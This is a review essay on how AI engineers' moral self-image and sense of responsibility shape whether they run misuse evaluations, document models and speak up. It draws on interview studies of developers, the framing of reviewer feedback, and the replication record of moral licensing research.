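# How the moral self-image of machine-learning engineers affects their adoption of safety practices

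## Moral self-image, safety practices and how they might be connected

Machine-learning engineers train, test and release the models behind AI products such as chatbots and coding assistants. To prevent harm, they check what a model does when someone tries to misuse it, record where it fails, tell others when something has gone wrong, and sometimes hold back a release. An engineer can do this safety work carefully, carelessly or not at all.

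Engineers, like most people, want to think of themselves as good, and they make some effort to protect that belief. Wanting to be good could lead them to test a model more thoroughly, but feeling sure of their own decency could also make testing seem less urgent. Engineers who are told they have behaved badly may argue with the critic instead of changing the model. The best way to ask engineers to take more care depends on which of these reactions is most common.

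### Moral self-image and moral identity

*The Moral Self-Image Scale* (Jordan, Leliveld and Tenbrunsel, 2015) describes moral self-image as a person's answer, at a given moment, to the question "How moral am I?" It can rise after a good deed and fall after a quarrel, and it need not match how moral the person really is. In the paper's example, a devout man who dedicates his life to helping poor children may think worse of himself after a quarrel with another driver than a self-absorbed banker does after a similar quarrel and a small donation.

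Jordan and colleagues measure moral self-image with nine traits: caring, compassionate, helpful, hard-working, friendly, fair, generous, honest and kind. People rate themselves on each trait from 1 to 9. For honesty, 1 means roughly "much less honest than the person I want to be" and 9 means "much more honest than the person I want to be". Because people compare themselves with their own ideals, an engineer with modest ideals can outscore a colleague who behaves better but has stricter ones. Jordan and colleagues also tried a version in which people compared themselves with what others want them to be, but they prefer the one based on personal ideals. A critic may judge an engineer by a different standard from the engineer's own.

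Moral identity is how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. Aquino and Reed (2002), in *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity*, built the standard questionnaire for it, and the nine traits come from them. They asked 228 business students at the University of Delaware to list the qualities of a moral person, merged the synonyms until 19 traits remained, and kept the nine that at least 30% of the students had mentioned. People who fill in the questionnaire first picture someone with these traits and imagine how that person would think, feel and act. Then they say how far they agree with ten statements. Five concern what Aquino and Reed call internalization, or how much it matters to the person to have the traits; one item amounts to "being like this is an important part of who I am". The other five concern symbolization, which is how far the person shows the traits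 to others through hobbies, clothes, reading or the organisations they join. (Working for a lab with a reputation for caution might count, though nobody had that in mind in 2002.)

An engineer who cares a great deal about being good has a strong moral identity. Their moral self-image can still be low just after they learn that a model they released gave someone dangerous advice. A colleague who rarely thinks about morality may be perfectly content with how moral they are. Moral identity also changes more slowly. Aquino and Reed expect it to stay fairly stable in people who hold it deeply, although a situation can make it more or less prominent in someone's mind. So a reviewer's message could change how moral the engineer feels or, separately, remind them that being moral matters to them.

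The trait list fits engineering rather badly. It includes "hard-working", so a remark about sloppy work might dent an engineer's moral self-image even if nobody mentions morality. But "conscientious", "dependable" and "trustworthy" were among the 19 traits and missed the final nine. An engineer who is kind, friendly and generous to colleagues could score very high without being asked whether they test their models. Aquino and Reed argue that nine traits are enough to bring related ones to mind. That is a fair defence of their own questionnaire, where people respond to the traits as a group, but it works less well for the Moral Self-Image Scale, where people rate themselves on each trait separately.

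### Safety practices and the five stages of uptake

A safety practice is a concrete act meant to reduce harm from an AI system. An everyday example is running an evaluation, which is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do. Another is writing documentation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of model cards, which describe a model's purpose, performance limits and known failure modes. The paper also covers reporting incidents and near misses so that others can respond and learn from them.

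Delaying or stopping a release is also a safety practice, and frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have done both. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI dropped a planned release, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Executives make these decisions. An engineer usually has a smaller part in them, such as flagging a bad result or declining to sign off.

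Believing that safety matters, or saying so in a meeting, is not a safety practice. Carrying out a practice doesn't guarantee that anyone is safer, either. For example, an engineer can diligently fill in a poor documentation template, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that most documentation frameworks still suit particular domains poorly.

Between hearing of a practice and making it a habit there are several places to stop. For a misuse evaluation, a test of how often a model helps with harmful requests, the stages look like this:

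1. Noticing. The engineer knows the release plan includes the evaluation and sees that it hasn't happened.
2. Agreeing. The engineer thinks the evaluation is worth the time.
3. Doing. The engineer runs it.
4. Keeping it up. The engineer runs it for the next release as well, and for the one with the impossible deadline.
5. Speaking up. The engineer says something when a colleague skips it.

The first four stages have a precedent in medicine. *The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance* (1996) proposed that doctors first become aware of a guideline, then agree with it, decide to adopt it, and finally follow it regularly. Researchers who use the model don't always require action at the third step. In *Design Process and Utilization of a Novel Clinical Decision Support System*, for instance, adoption means that a clinician intends to use a practice, and only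 adherence means that someone has observed them using it. In the list above, "doing" means using the practice, not just intending to. Uptake means stages three and four together, so a survey in which engineers endorse evaluations measures agreement, not uptake.

The order is not strict either. An engineer may think an evaluation is pointless but run it anyway because the release software requires it. That engineer has skipped a stage, and might stop running the evaluation if the software no longer required it.

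A different line of research covers speaking up, which psychologists call safety voice. *Walking the Plank*, which concerns experiments on safety voice, describes it as raising a concern with managers, co-workers or the public to prevent harm. Its opposite, safety silence, means actively holding back a concern, so an engineer who never noticed the missing evaluation is not silent in this sense. *Impact of leadership styles on safety performance in risky workplaces* (2026) draws a similar distinction between safety compliance, which means following the rules of one's own job, and safety participation, which means contributing to safety beyond those rules. An engineer could therefore do the first four stages very well and never attempt the fifth.

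### One missed evaluation, three messages

Suppose a team has planned a misuse evaluation for a new model. On Friday the engineer in charge is short of time and releases the model without running the evaluation. On Monday a reviewer finds the results page empty and writes to the engineer. Here are three versions of the message.

- As an accusation: "The model went out on Friday without the misuse evaluation. You put your deadline ahead of the people it could hurt, and that tells me what sort of person you are. Please run it today."
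- As a lapse of craft: "The model went out on Friday without the misuse evaluation. We have no baseline now, so if the next version helps with more harmful requests, we won't be able to tell. Please run it today."
- As a moral appeal: "The model went out on Friday without the misuse evaluation. We planned that test because none of us wants our model to hurt someone when we could have caught the problem. Please run it today."

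The first and last sentences are the same each time. This matters for a fair comparison because real accusations often leave out the request, which gives the engineer nothing to comply with.

The first message presents a safety failure as evidence of bad character or bad motives, which we can call the accusation frame. Philosophers distinguish this kind of blame from rating something poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) credits the distinction to J. J. C. Smart, who pointed out that a professor can criticize a young philosopher's writing in a recommendation letter without blaming them for it. Blaming someone also means holding them responsible and, on Michael Zimmerman's account, recording a debit in their moral ledger.

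The second message uses the craft frame, which presents a safety practice as part of doing the technical job well. Software engineers already have rules for writing this way. Google's *How to write code review comments* tells reviewers to comment on the code, not the developer, and to explain their reasons. In its example of a bad comment, the reviewer asks why "you" used threads, a way of running several tasks at once, when they obviously had no benefit. In the good version, the reviewer writes that the threads add complexity without making the system faster.

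Google's bad example stings even though it contains no moral language. Judging the person is separate from giving a moral reason. The accusation does both, while "Only a careless engineer forgets a baseline" judges the person without giving a moral reason. In the moral appeal, the speaker gives a moral reason to act without judging the engineer, by invoking a value the team already holds and asking for the next step. Much of the debate over whether "moralising" works treats accusation and appeal as the same thing, so evidence against one gets used against the other.

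A moral appeal also differs from an economic argument, such as "This could cost us customers." *The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) compares the moral and economic language that employees use when trying to interest management in a social issue. An engineer can likewise appeal to the manager who set the deadline.

Shulman, Shnitzer-Akuka and Reifen-Tagar (2021), in *The cost of attributing moral blame*, make a related distinction for animal-welfare campaigns, which often blame meat-eaters while describing the suffering of animals. They contrast blaming messages with absolving ones, which place responsibility for past harm elsewhere. The moral appeal to the engineer neither blames nor absolves anyone.

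The engineer may not hear it that way. Shulman and colleagues point out that a message can imply blame without stating it, and an engineer who already feels uneasy about Friday may read "none of us wants our model to hurt someone" as "except, apparently, you". A message's wording and the engineer's interpretation of it therefore need separate measures. Wording can also change what the message appeals to. *Once Dishonest, Always Dishonest?* (Pagliaro, Ellemers and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes a moral ideal that people might try to reach from a moral obligation they have to meet. The reviewer's message appeals to an ideal, but "you owe it to our users" would turn it into an obligation.

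There is also a serious case for accusation. *What's the Point of Blame* (Fricker, 2016) argues that the point of blame, in its basic form, is to bring the wrongdoer's moral understanding closer to the blamer's. The engineer may not see that strangers bore the risk of Friday's shortcut. The craft message would get the engineer to produce the baseline but might not correct that misunderstanding. The moral appeal at least mentions the strangers, but it assumes the engineer already cares about them.

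### From message to behaviour

The usual argument about tone assumes that a message affects the engineer's moral self-image, that the engineer responds with defence or repair, and that this response determines what happens to the evaluation.

Suppose a reviewer accuses an engineer of skipping a safety evaluation, with the rest of the team copied in. In a model by the psychologists Gausel and Leach, summarised in *Weight Bias Internalization*, people weigh both what a failure means for their view of themselves and what others will now think of them. A defensive response protects the engineer's self-image by discrediting the critic, disputing the charge or withdrawing, and leaves the behaviour unchanged. The engineer might reply that the reviewer has never had to ship anything, or that this evaluation never finds a problem anyway. To repair the failure, the engineer would run the evaluation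 and post the results by that evening. *Overcoming the threat of anti-bias interventions* (2025) makes a pessimistic claim about anti-prejudice training, a different setting: evidence of their own bias threatens people, and the threat keeps them from engaging with the training.

Psychologists often use shame and guilt to explain whether people defend themselves or make amends. *When style meets strategy* (2026) distinguishes shame ("I am a bad person") from guilt ("I did something bad"). The accusation invites shame, while the moral appeal, if it stings at all, should invite guilt, which researchers have linked more closely to making amends. But *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* points out that people also defend themselves against guilt, by denying intent or playing down the damage, and that the wish to make amends depends on first admitting responsibility.

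Some theorists expect the same dip in self-image to have the opposite effect. In Jordan and colleagues' account, a weak moral self-image prompts people to act morally, and a strong one lets them relax. The accused engineer should then work harder, at least for a while, but the extra effort might not go into safety. An engineer who spends Monday helping a new colleague may feel decent again by the evening without having run the evaluation.

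"Repair" needs a clear definition for a similar reason. Here it means correcting the fault, but Pagliaro and colleagues use it to mean restoring one's reputation, which they measure by how willing people are to explain and justify themselves to their group. By that measure, a long, apologetic post in the team channel counts as repair, even though it changes nothing for the model's users.

Moral self-image is the middle step in this chain, and the one researchers have checked least. According to *The positive effect of moral self-concept on fraudulent behavior* (2025), most earlier studies inferred how moral people felt from their past behavior instead of measuring it. A manager could learn something useful about blame from an experiment in which blamed people changed less than others, but the result would not show that self-image was the reason. To show that, researchers would have to measure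 moral self-image after each kind of message and then check whether the engineers ran the evaluation.

The main rival explanation is that incentives and authority decide the outcome, whatever engineers feel about themselves. For example, managers two levels up may have set the launch date, and another team may have had the computing time. There is again a parallel in medicine. *Adopting Immunization Recommendations* (Freed, Pathman and colleagues, 1998) traces doctors' progress towards following a guideline to the medical practice they work in as well as to the information they receive. One way to test the two explanations is to send the three messages to engineers who have the same deadline, budget and power to delay a release. The number of completed evaluations should differ between messages if the chain is right, and hardly differ if the rival explanation is right.

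## How AI developers see their own moral responsibility

AI developers mostly describe themselves and their colleagues as well-meaning people. They disagree far more about what they are responsible for. One developer of health-care software thinks the people who built a system are partly to blame if it wrongly labels a patient, while another thinks the decision belongs to the doctor. These two developers would react very differently to a reviewer's message about a missed evaluation.

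Most of the direct evidence comes from two sets of 40 interviews. Tricia Griffin, who discusses her research in Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, interviewed developers around the world about the ethics of their work between February and October 2022. She found most of them through LinkedIn and checked their profiles to confirm that they built AI systems. They agreed not to discuss particular projects or employers, which made it easier to talk frankly but leaves no way to compare what they said with what they built.

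Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022) conducted the other set of interviews for *Not in my AI*, with people in the United States who worked on predictive software for hospitals, insurers and other health-care organisations. They contacted 76 people in 2019 and 2020, and 40 agreed to an hour-long video interview. Sixteen of the 40 were senior managers. The interviewers asked about benefits, harms and regulation, but never directly about responsibility, so the researchers picked out what people said about it unprompted. Griffin's interviewees knew that the subject was ethics, and people uninterested in it could decline. Nichol's interviewees had less reason to try to appear ethical, but those who said nothing about responsibility may simply not have thought to mention it.

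Even in medicine, AI developers are understudied. Fantus, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* that earlier research has mostly asked clinicians, patients and health-system leaders. Both sets of interviews also ended before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and neither focused on frontier labs.

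### Good intentions and neutral tools

Griffin's interviewees talked about wanting to help people, advance science or improve the industry they worked in. They all accepted that AI sometimes causes harm, but they blamed developers' lack of knowledge rather than bad intentions. They often described themselves by what they were not, and one said developers were "not evil geniuses sitting in our lair". An engineer can easily meet that standard without ever running an evaluation. Griffin didn't measure moral self-image, so nobody knows how these developers would have rated themselves on Jordan and colleagues' nine traits.

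Some were less flattering about other developers' motives. One thought most were in it for the money. Another said colleagues had become so protective of their personal brands that they took any comment on their code as a personal attack, which made it harder to review. This is one person's complaint, but it matters for the craft frame, which depends on engineers not taking code review personally.

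Almost half the group, 17 people, called AI development neither ethical nor unethical. They hadn't weighed the question. As one of them put it, developers don't think of themselves as unethical, but "only because we're not wondering". Griffin also asked whether the occupation had a higher purpose, as medicine aims at health. The most common answer, from ten people, was that it depends on the employer: health in a hospital, justice in a law firm, and perhaps just accuracy at a weapons manufacturer. Griffin calls such developers ethical chameleons because they take on the ethics of whichever industry hires them.

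Many interviewees also described AI as "just a tool", which puts the responsibility on whoever uses it. They found this view harder to maintain when they talked about their own work. One described deciding how much to aim for on a measure of safety and a measure of fairness, which is an ethical decision even if it looks like a technical one. An engineer who sets the pass mark for a misuse evaluation also makes an ethical decision, because the pass mark determines how much help with harmful requests the team will accept. Griffin calls this "veiled agency", meaning that developers have more ethical influence than they notice because they exercise it through technical choices.

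A developer can also think well of their own work while thinking badly of their employer. One researcher at a large technology company told Griffin that all such companies are evil at some level, and said they coped by making sure they could stand by their own work. Someone like this has a strong reason to run an evaluation properly, but may have much less reason to object when the company ignores the results.

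### What moral engagement consists of

In a later analysis, apparently of the same health-care interviews, Nichol's group found that 70% of the developers made at least one statement showing moral engagement. Most of these statements showed only that the developer was aware of a moral issue. Fewer developers accepted some responsibility, connected the issue with their own values, saw something they could do about it or recognised a conflict of interest.

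The clearest example of the fuller kind of engagement comes from a developer, quoted by Nichol and colleagues, who described algorithms that help decide whether to pay health-insurance claims. Wherever the developer sets the threshold, the system will make some mistakes, either paying claims it should refuse or refusing claims it should pay. The developer said that the people commissioning such systems don't really understand the setting, so the data scientist has to choose it. Given that choice, the developer would rather see claims paid than denied. This person saw that the technical choice was also a moral one, accepted that it was theirs to make, and made it with the patients in mind.

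Another developer worried about models that predict cost, which is easy to measure but can lead to irrelevant or harmful predictions. This developer helped steer a separate team towards predicting other outcomes. A third said they probably wouldn't work at their company if they didn't think its products would benefit the people on the insurance plans.

But few of the developers described doing anything to prevent harm. In terms of the stages of uptake, the 70% are mainly people who notice a problem, including some who agree that they should deal with it. Nichol and colleagues suggest that those who described no preventive action may not have known what to do or felt able to do it. Some may also have acted without mentioning it, since nobody asked.

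Griffin's interviews suggest that noticing ethical issues is common among developers, at least among those willing to talk about ethics. Thirty-two of the 40 interviewees could name a specific ethical debate in their field, most often about biased data, and only three said they knew of none. Twenty-seven had been unsure at some point in the previous five years how to handle a dataset or model ethically.

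Griffin also asked the developers whom they admired. They named people who had taken public risks, such as Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about US government surveillance, and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher. Courage was the quality they mentioned most. Some also admired careful work. One said that well-documented, accessible code was the first hint that its author was thinking about other people. For a developer like that, a request for better documentation is already a moral appeal, so it may not matter much whether a reviewer presents it as a matter of craft or of morality.

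### Passing responsibility on

Nichol and colleagues also collected statements in which developers distanced themselves from harm, and sorted them into eight kinds. Half of them play down the risk:

- Health-care AI is no more dangerous than technology in other fields.
- Medicine without AI is worse.
- The benefits justify the risks.
- The risks belong to other kinds of AI, not the kind I work on.

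The rest play down the developer's part in it:

- The clinician makes the final decision.
- Any harm comes from how people use the product.
- It isn't my job, or I don't have the expertise.
- Regulation will prevent the harm.

These statements resemble moral disengagement, the reasoning that lets people take part in harm without feeling responsible for it. Nichol and colleagues rightly avoid claiming that this psychological process was at work, because some of the statements may be true. A doctor relying on gut feeling may do worse than a model, and clinicians often do have the last word. The important question is whether the developer has checked. A developer who has watched clinicians overrule the model can reasonably say "the clinician decides", but without that evidence the claim is a convenient one.

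Almost no developers made both engaged and distancing statements, but the developer who would leave if the products didn't help people made both. This person also described raising a possible misuse with the company, hearing that federal law already prohibited it, and feeling more or less all right about carrying on. Speaking up about a problem and then passing responsibility for it to the law seems a more familiar pattern than being wholly engaged or wholly distant.

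In *Excuses, excuses* (2025), Griffin, Brian Green and Jos Welie take a harder line. According to Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame*, they criticise four excuses that developers give:

- Intention: "We are only responsible for the intended use." They reply that a developer who can foresee a misuse should at least design against it.
- Ignorance: "We couldn't have known how people would use it." They reply that the people who choose and refine the data are in the best position to anticipate misuse.
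- Compulsion: "We were told to." They accept that the pressure is real, but point out that developers still choose parameters and thresholds.
- Inevitability: "Some harm is bound to happen." They reply that this is a reason to reduce it.

The reply about compulsion works well for the insurance claims, where the developer controlled the threshold, but less well for a launch date set by someone two levels up. The reply about ignorance is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because people use them for things that no developer planned. But a misuse evaluation exists to find such uses, so an engineer who skips it has partly chosen not to know about them.

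*Excuses, excuses* also examines whether developers count as moral agents in the sense of Alasdair MacIntyre, a philosopher who wrote about how social roles shape character. According to Devdiscourse, developers would have to see themselves as more than their job, have a community with which they can discuss moral questions, and work somewhere that makes ethical action possible. Griffin, Green and Welie looked for evidence in 12 empirical studies of developers and concluded that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their role, but lack the community and often the right working conditions. The first finding doesn't apply to all developers, since Devdiscourse reports that a notable group admitted they had never seriously considered how their code affects society.

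In Griffin's interviews, developers described where they had gone, or would go, for help with an ethical problem. Fifteen mentioned colleagues, 11 mentioned managers, and nine said they had nowhere to go. Nobody mentioned a code of ethics. All 38 people she asked thought developers should have some ethics training, although one admitted that their fellow students would not have taken the class seriously. The developers generally preferred experts who would join in the daily work.

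Griffin also asked the developers whether they could pause a project, or pull part of a working system, to investigate a possible harm. Seventeen said yes, 13 said they could only raise it with a manager, and seven said no. She then asked whether developers in their position should have this power. Sixteen thought so, but 18 thought they should only be able to escalate the problem. Many of these developers therefore think they should raise the alarm but leave the decision to stop the project to somebody else. They could be evading responsibility, or this could be a sensible view for a junior engineer who sees only one part of a large system. The developers were describing their own authority, and Griffin couldn't check whether anyone would have let them use it.

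Some developers quietly resist unethical requests. Griffin told Maastricht University that they may deliberately do a bad job or claim that the request isn't technically feasible. This may ease the developer's conscience, but nobody else learns about the ethical objection, and the next person given the task might do it well.

Dominic Burbidge, who also draws on MacIntyre, argues that AI ethics should begin with the moral habits of the people who write the code. A reply in The New Atlantis, *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics*, accepts this starting point but argues that it is not sufficient. MacIntyre's conditions, as Griffin and her co-authors use them, support the reply, because developers can work on seeing themselves as more than their jobs but can't create a community or set a tolerable deadline alone.

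### Learning what counts as engineering

Many of Griffin's interviewees had come to AI from mechanical, chemical or electrical engineering, so some of their views about what their job includes may have come from their degrees.

Sociologist Erin Cech surveyed more than 300 engineering students at four US institutions (National Society of Professional Engineers, *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?*, 2014). *Trained to Disengage*, an earlier conference paper from the project, names the institutions as MIT, Olin College, Smith College and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The students answered questions once a year for four years and again 18 months after graduating (EdTech Magazine, 2013). In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, Cech tracked how much they valued their professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences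 of technology, understanding how people use machines, and social consciousness.

Engineering students' concern for public welfare fell during their degree and did not recover among those who took engineering jobs, according to *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*, UNC Charlotte's summary of Cech's findings. Cech attributes this to students learning to treat ethical and social questions as a distraction from "real" engineering. The students saw ethics, policy and writing as less central to their programmes than maths and science. Those who thought their programme emphasised ethical and social issues later scored higher on all four measures of concern for public welfare, though students who already cared about ethics may have been more likely to notice it in the curriculum.

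The four schools differed surprisingly little, given their very different histories and missions. Cech's explanation can account for this if the culture is common to engineering as a whole. But a general loss of idealism between ages 18 and 22 could also explain it, and if history students showed a similar decline, there would be much less reason to blame engineering education. The decline also doesn't appear in every group of engineering students. In another set of repeated surveys, students' social consciousness stayed steady and they consistently rated health and safety as most important.

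If Cech is right, engineers finish their training with an idea of good engineering that has little to do with the public. Such an engineer could see themselves as a good person and still regard a misuse evaluation as someone else's job. This is a guess, because Cech measured what students cared about, not how moral they felt. Her students also started college no later than 2008, before machine learning was a common career, and many people in AI labs never studied engineering.

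Cech's later research deals with working engineers rather than the same students. *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* (Goldenkoff and Cech) reports that, in a survey of over 500 engineers, those with formal training in ethics and public welfare were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have acted on one. *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape...* (Cech, Finelli and colleagues, 2022) found that engineers who recalled such training were also less likely to call an ethical dilemma irrelevant to their work, or to expect colleagues to respect them less for reporting it.

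These results are encouraging because they include action, which the interviews mostly couldn't show. But the engineers reported their own behaviour, and those who already cared about ethics may have chosen more of the training or remembered it better. Training may also mainly teach people to recognise ethical issues, in which case trained engineers would report more issues and have more occasions to act, even in identical workplaces.

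### Who AI researchers hold responsible

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from different countries rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 5% for every risk. They assigned the most responsibility for dealing with these risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as governments, regulators and standards bodies.

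We can infer little from this about how an individual engineer feels, because the experts were rating categories of actor, and "general-purpose AI developers" is easy to read as the companies. Everyone at a frontier lab could agree that the lab is responsible and still assume the safety team will act on that responsibility.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers only AI systems that might have experiences of their own. On a scale centred on zero, AI researchers averaged 0.79 in favour of developers introducing safeguards now, and the public averaged 1.43. The researchers were nearly neutral on governments passing regulation now (−0.09). So they accept that developers have a duty here, though less strongly than the public does, and they prefer safeguards introduced by developers to government regulation. This is roughly what one would expect from people who think their profession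 is well-intentioned, but they may just doubt that governments understand the subject. Their answers might be quite different for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Self-images in frontier labs

Researchers have much less evidence about how people at frontier labs see themselves. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers the AI scene in San Francisco, gave a first-hand account on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. She had interviewed researchers from the labs, some of them friends and some strangers, for an hour each about AI and its effects. The conversations were off the record and she doesn't say how many there were, so her account is a set of well-informed impressions.

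Almost everyone told Sun they had no idea what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old, because they expected AI to eliminate so many jobs. Some also thought it might kill everyone. When she asked why they were building it, the most common answer, by her account, was that AI will do harm along the way, but if it goes well it will cure diseases, make goods cheap and free people from work they dislike. Developers in Griffin's interviews also talked about making the world better, although mostly through more modest projects.

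Sun also met many people who think the technology is inevitable and that if their lab doesn't build it, another one will. Devdiscourse lists inevitability among the excuses in the 12 studies, but there it concerns harms such as bias and unemployment, not the technology itself. The evidence here for the broader view in the labs is Sun's impression.

The careful builder also believes that someone will build the technology, but concludes that it should therefore be someone who cares about safety. Sun illustrates this with an imagined Anthropic employee who worries about the consequences but sees that OpenAI, xAI and Google would continue without them. The portrait is plausible, and Sun has talked to the kind of people it depicts, but it is her paraphrase of their attitude. Nobody has measured how many lab employees share this attitude or whether those who do are more careful.

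The technician who leaves ethics to others is the best documented of the four types. Seventeen of Griffin's interviewees thought their occupation was morally neutral, and Nichol and colleagues recorded developers saying that harm was outside their job. But this evidence comes from health care and other industries. Frontier labs might have fewer technicians of this kind, because it is hard to work at one without hearing about the dangers of AI. Or they might have more, because large teams divide the work into small pieces and often have a separate safety team.

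One person can have several of these motives at once. Sun's imagined Anthropic employee wants to make AI safer and also thinks "might as well get my bag", meaning a financial stake in the company before AI makes other work worth less. The podcast's summary, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026), lists this self-interest alongside the optimism and the sense of inevitability. Sun says talk of a "permanent underclass" is partly an edgy joke, but that young people have taken jobs at AI labs because they feared ending up in it.

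She has also met a few influential people who don't much mind whether humans stay in control, though she says they are a small minority. Someone who thinks more intelligent machines deserve to inherit the future could live up to their own ideals, and feel entirely moral, while doing nothing to keep those machines under human control.

These self-images would probably affect how an engineer responds to a missed misuse evaluation. An optimist might worry that the delay will lead to deaths. One of Griffin's interviewees had met developers who questioned whether it was ethical to hold back a model that could be saving people. Someone who believes in inevitability may think the evaluation makes no difference, because a rival will release something similar next month. A technician will probably run the evaluation if it is on their task list. The careful builder should be the most troubled, but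 may also find it hardest to believe that they were careless, because taking more care than the competition is their reason for being there.

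## How a good self-image can reduce safety effort

Psychology research suggests two opposite predictions about engineers who feel sure they are careful. One is moral consistency, in which people who see themselves as good, or who have just done something good, go on to do more good. The other is moral licensing, in which they feel freer to behave badly or to do less good.

### Moral identity and moral behaviour

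People who care more about being moral tend to behave somewhat better. *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?* (Hertz and Krettenauer, 2016) combined 111 studies from fields including business, education and sport, and found a correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. Moral identity therefore accounts for roughly 5% of the differences in how people behave (0.22 squared). If both follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for moral identity has about a 57% chance of also being in the top half for moral behaviour.

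Some people may exaggerate both how much they care and how well they behave, but this explains little of the result. The correlation was 0.25 in studies that relied entirely on self-reports, and 0.21 when researchers or other people reported on the behaviour. It was 0.24 for ethical behaviour towards an organisation or profession, the category closest to safety practices.

None of this proves that moral identity causes good behaviour. Hertz and Krettenauer also found that it predicts behaviour no better than other psychological measures. Their result concerns moral identity, while licensing is supposed to depend on moral self-image.

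### The original licensing experiments

Moral licensing became a popular research topic after *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reported three experiments with Princeton students.

In the first study, some of the 200 students judged whether five sexist statements about "most women", such as that most women are not really smart, were right or wrong. Others judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject. Everyone then imagined running a cement company and said whether a job negotiating on building sites suited a man or a woman better. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured a man, men who had judged the "most women" statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had judged the "some women" statements. The women's answers hardly differed between groups.

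In the second experiment, 132 students first picked one of five applicants for a consulting job. The best-qualified applicant was a white man for some students, and a white woman or a Black man for others. Students who had the chance to pick the woman or the Black man then favoured a man, or a white person, more strongly for a different job (4.8, against 4.4 for the other students).

The third experiment tested whether the students had simply worried less about what the experimenter thought of them. Some students answered the second question for a new experimenter who appeared not to have seen their first choice. They averaged 4.8, compared with 4.9 for students who had the same experimenter throughout and 4.2 for students with no chance to pick a Black applicant first. Monin and Miller concluded that people were partly reassuring themselves, not only managing their reputation. This result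 matters most for moral self-image, but it comes from 30 students split between three groups.

Monin and Miller think credentials make people less worried about acting on a preference they already have, rather than giving them a new wish to discriminate. Similarly, an engineer with a deadline already has a reason to skip an evaluation, and might feel less uneasy about skipping it after writing a thorough safety report the week before. People can also earn a credential without sacrificing anything, for example by choosing the best-qualified applicant, so filling in a documentation template might be enough for an engineer.

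### How much of the effect survives

Later research initially seemed to confirm the effect. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of d = 0.31, which means that people with a moral licence behaved, on average, about a third of a standard deviation worse than people without one. But published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggested that researchers were leaving disappointing results unpublished.

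Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for publication bias in two ways. Small studies usually need large effects to reach statistical significance, so selective publication can make their published effects look larger than those of big studies. The first method fits a line relating effect size to precision and uses it to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. This gave d = −0.05, or no licensing. The second method estimates how likely non-significant results are to go unpublished and adjusts for it, which gave d = 0.18. Kuper and Bott suspect that even 0.18 is too high, though they can't rule out a small effect.

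Large replications have mostly been discouraging. When many laboratories repeated one of Monin and Miller's experiments with 3,134 people, they found an effect size of 0.15, down from 0.87 in the original. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated Monin and Miller's second experiment online with 932 Americans. The effect was close to zero for ethnicity. For gender it was reversed, with people who had been offered a female star applicant less inclined to favour a man afterwards.

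*No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect* (Chambers, 2024) called this a "resounding non-replication". One of the reviewers, Štěpán Bahník, wondered whether the meaning of the task had changed. Students twenty years ago may have felt that they were choosing a Black applicant despite his race, while people today may feel that they are choosing him because of it. That could explain why this experiment failed to replicate, but the problem extends beyond this experiment.

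Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated a random sample of licensing studies that could run online, using samples two and a half times as large, and compared 25 findings. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but 8% (two) of the replicated findings, and one of those two was only marginally significant. Five findings (20%) showed consistency instead, and the other 18 showed neither effect. About one of 25 tests should come out significant by chance, so the single significant licensing result is weak evidence on its own, but the five consistency results are harder to attribute to chance.

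One good argument for not giving up on licensing is that it may occur only when someone is watching, and online participants are alone with a screen. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and sorted them by whether anyone was watching. After correcting for publication bias, it estimated an effect of about 0.5 when participants knew that someone would see what they did, and about zero when nobody would. On this account, people who have shown others that they are good can behave slightly worse without losing their reputation. However, the estimate for observed behaviour comes from only 11 results, and its plausible range extends to zero.

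Licensing may also depend on the type of behaviour. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, found licensing when the second act was itself bad, such as cheating (an average effect of 0.25 before correcting for missing studies), but not when people only did less good, such as giving less to charity. They also found slight evidence against the reputation account. If licensing depends on reputation, it should disappear when a different audience sees the second act, but there was no clear difference between studies with one audience and studies with two. However, both averages were close to zero, so there was little licensing for a change of audience to remove.

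The strongest result in the review was a kind of consistency, in which people who agreed to a small request to help were more likely to agree to a larger one afterwards. In one of the reviewed studies, people who had agreed to promote a blood drive were more willing to give blood.

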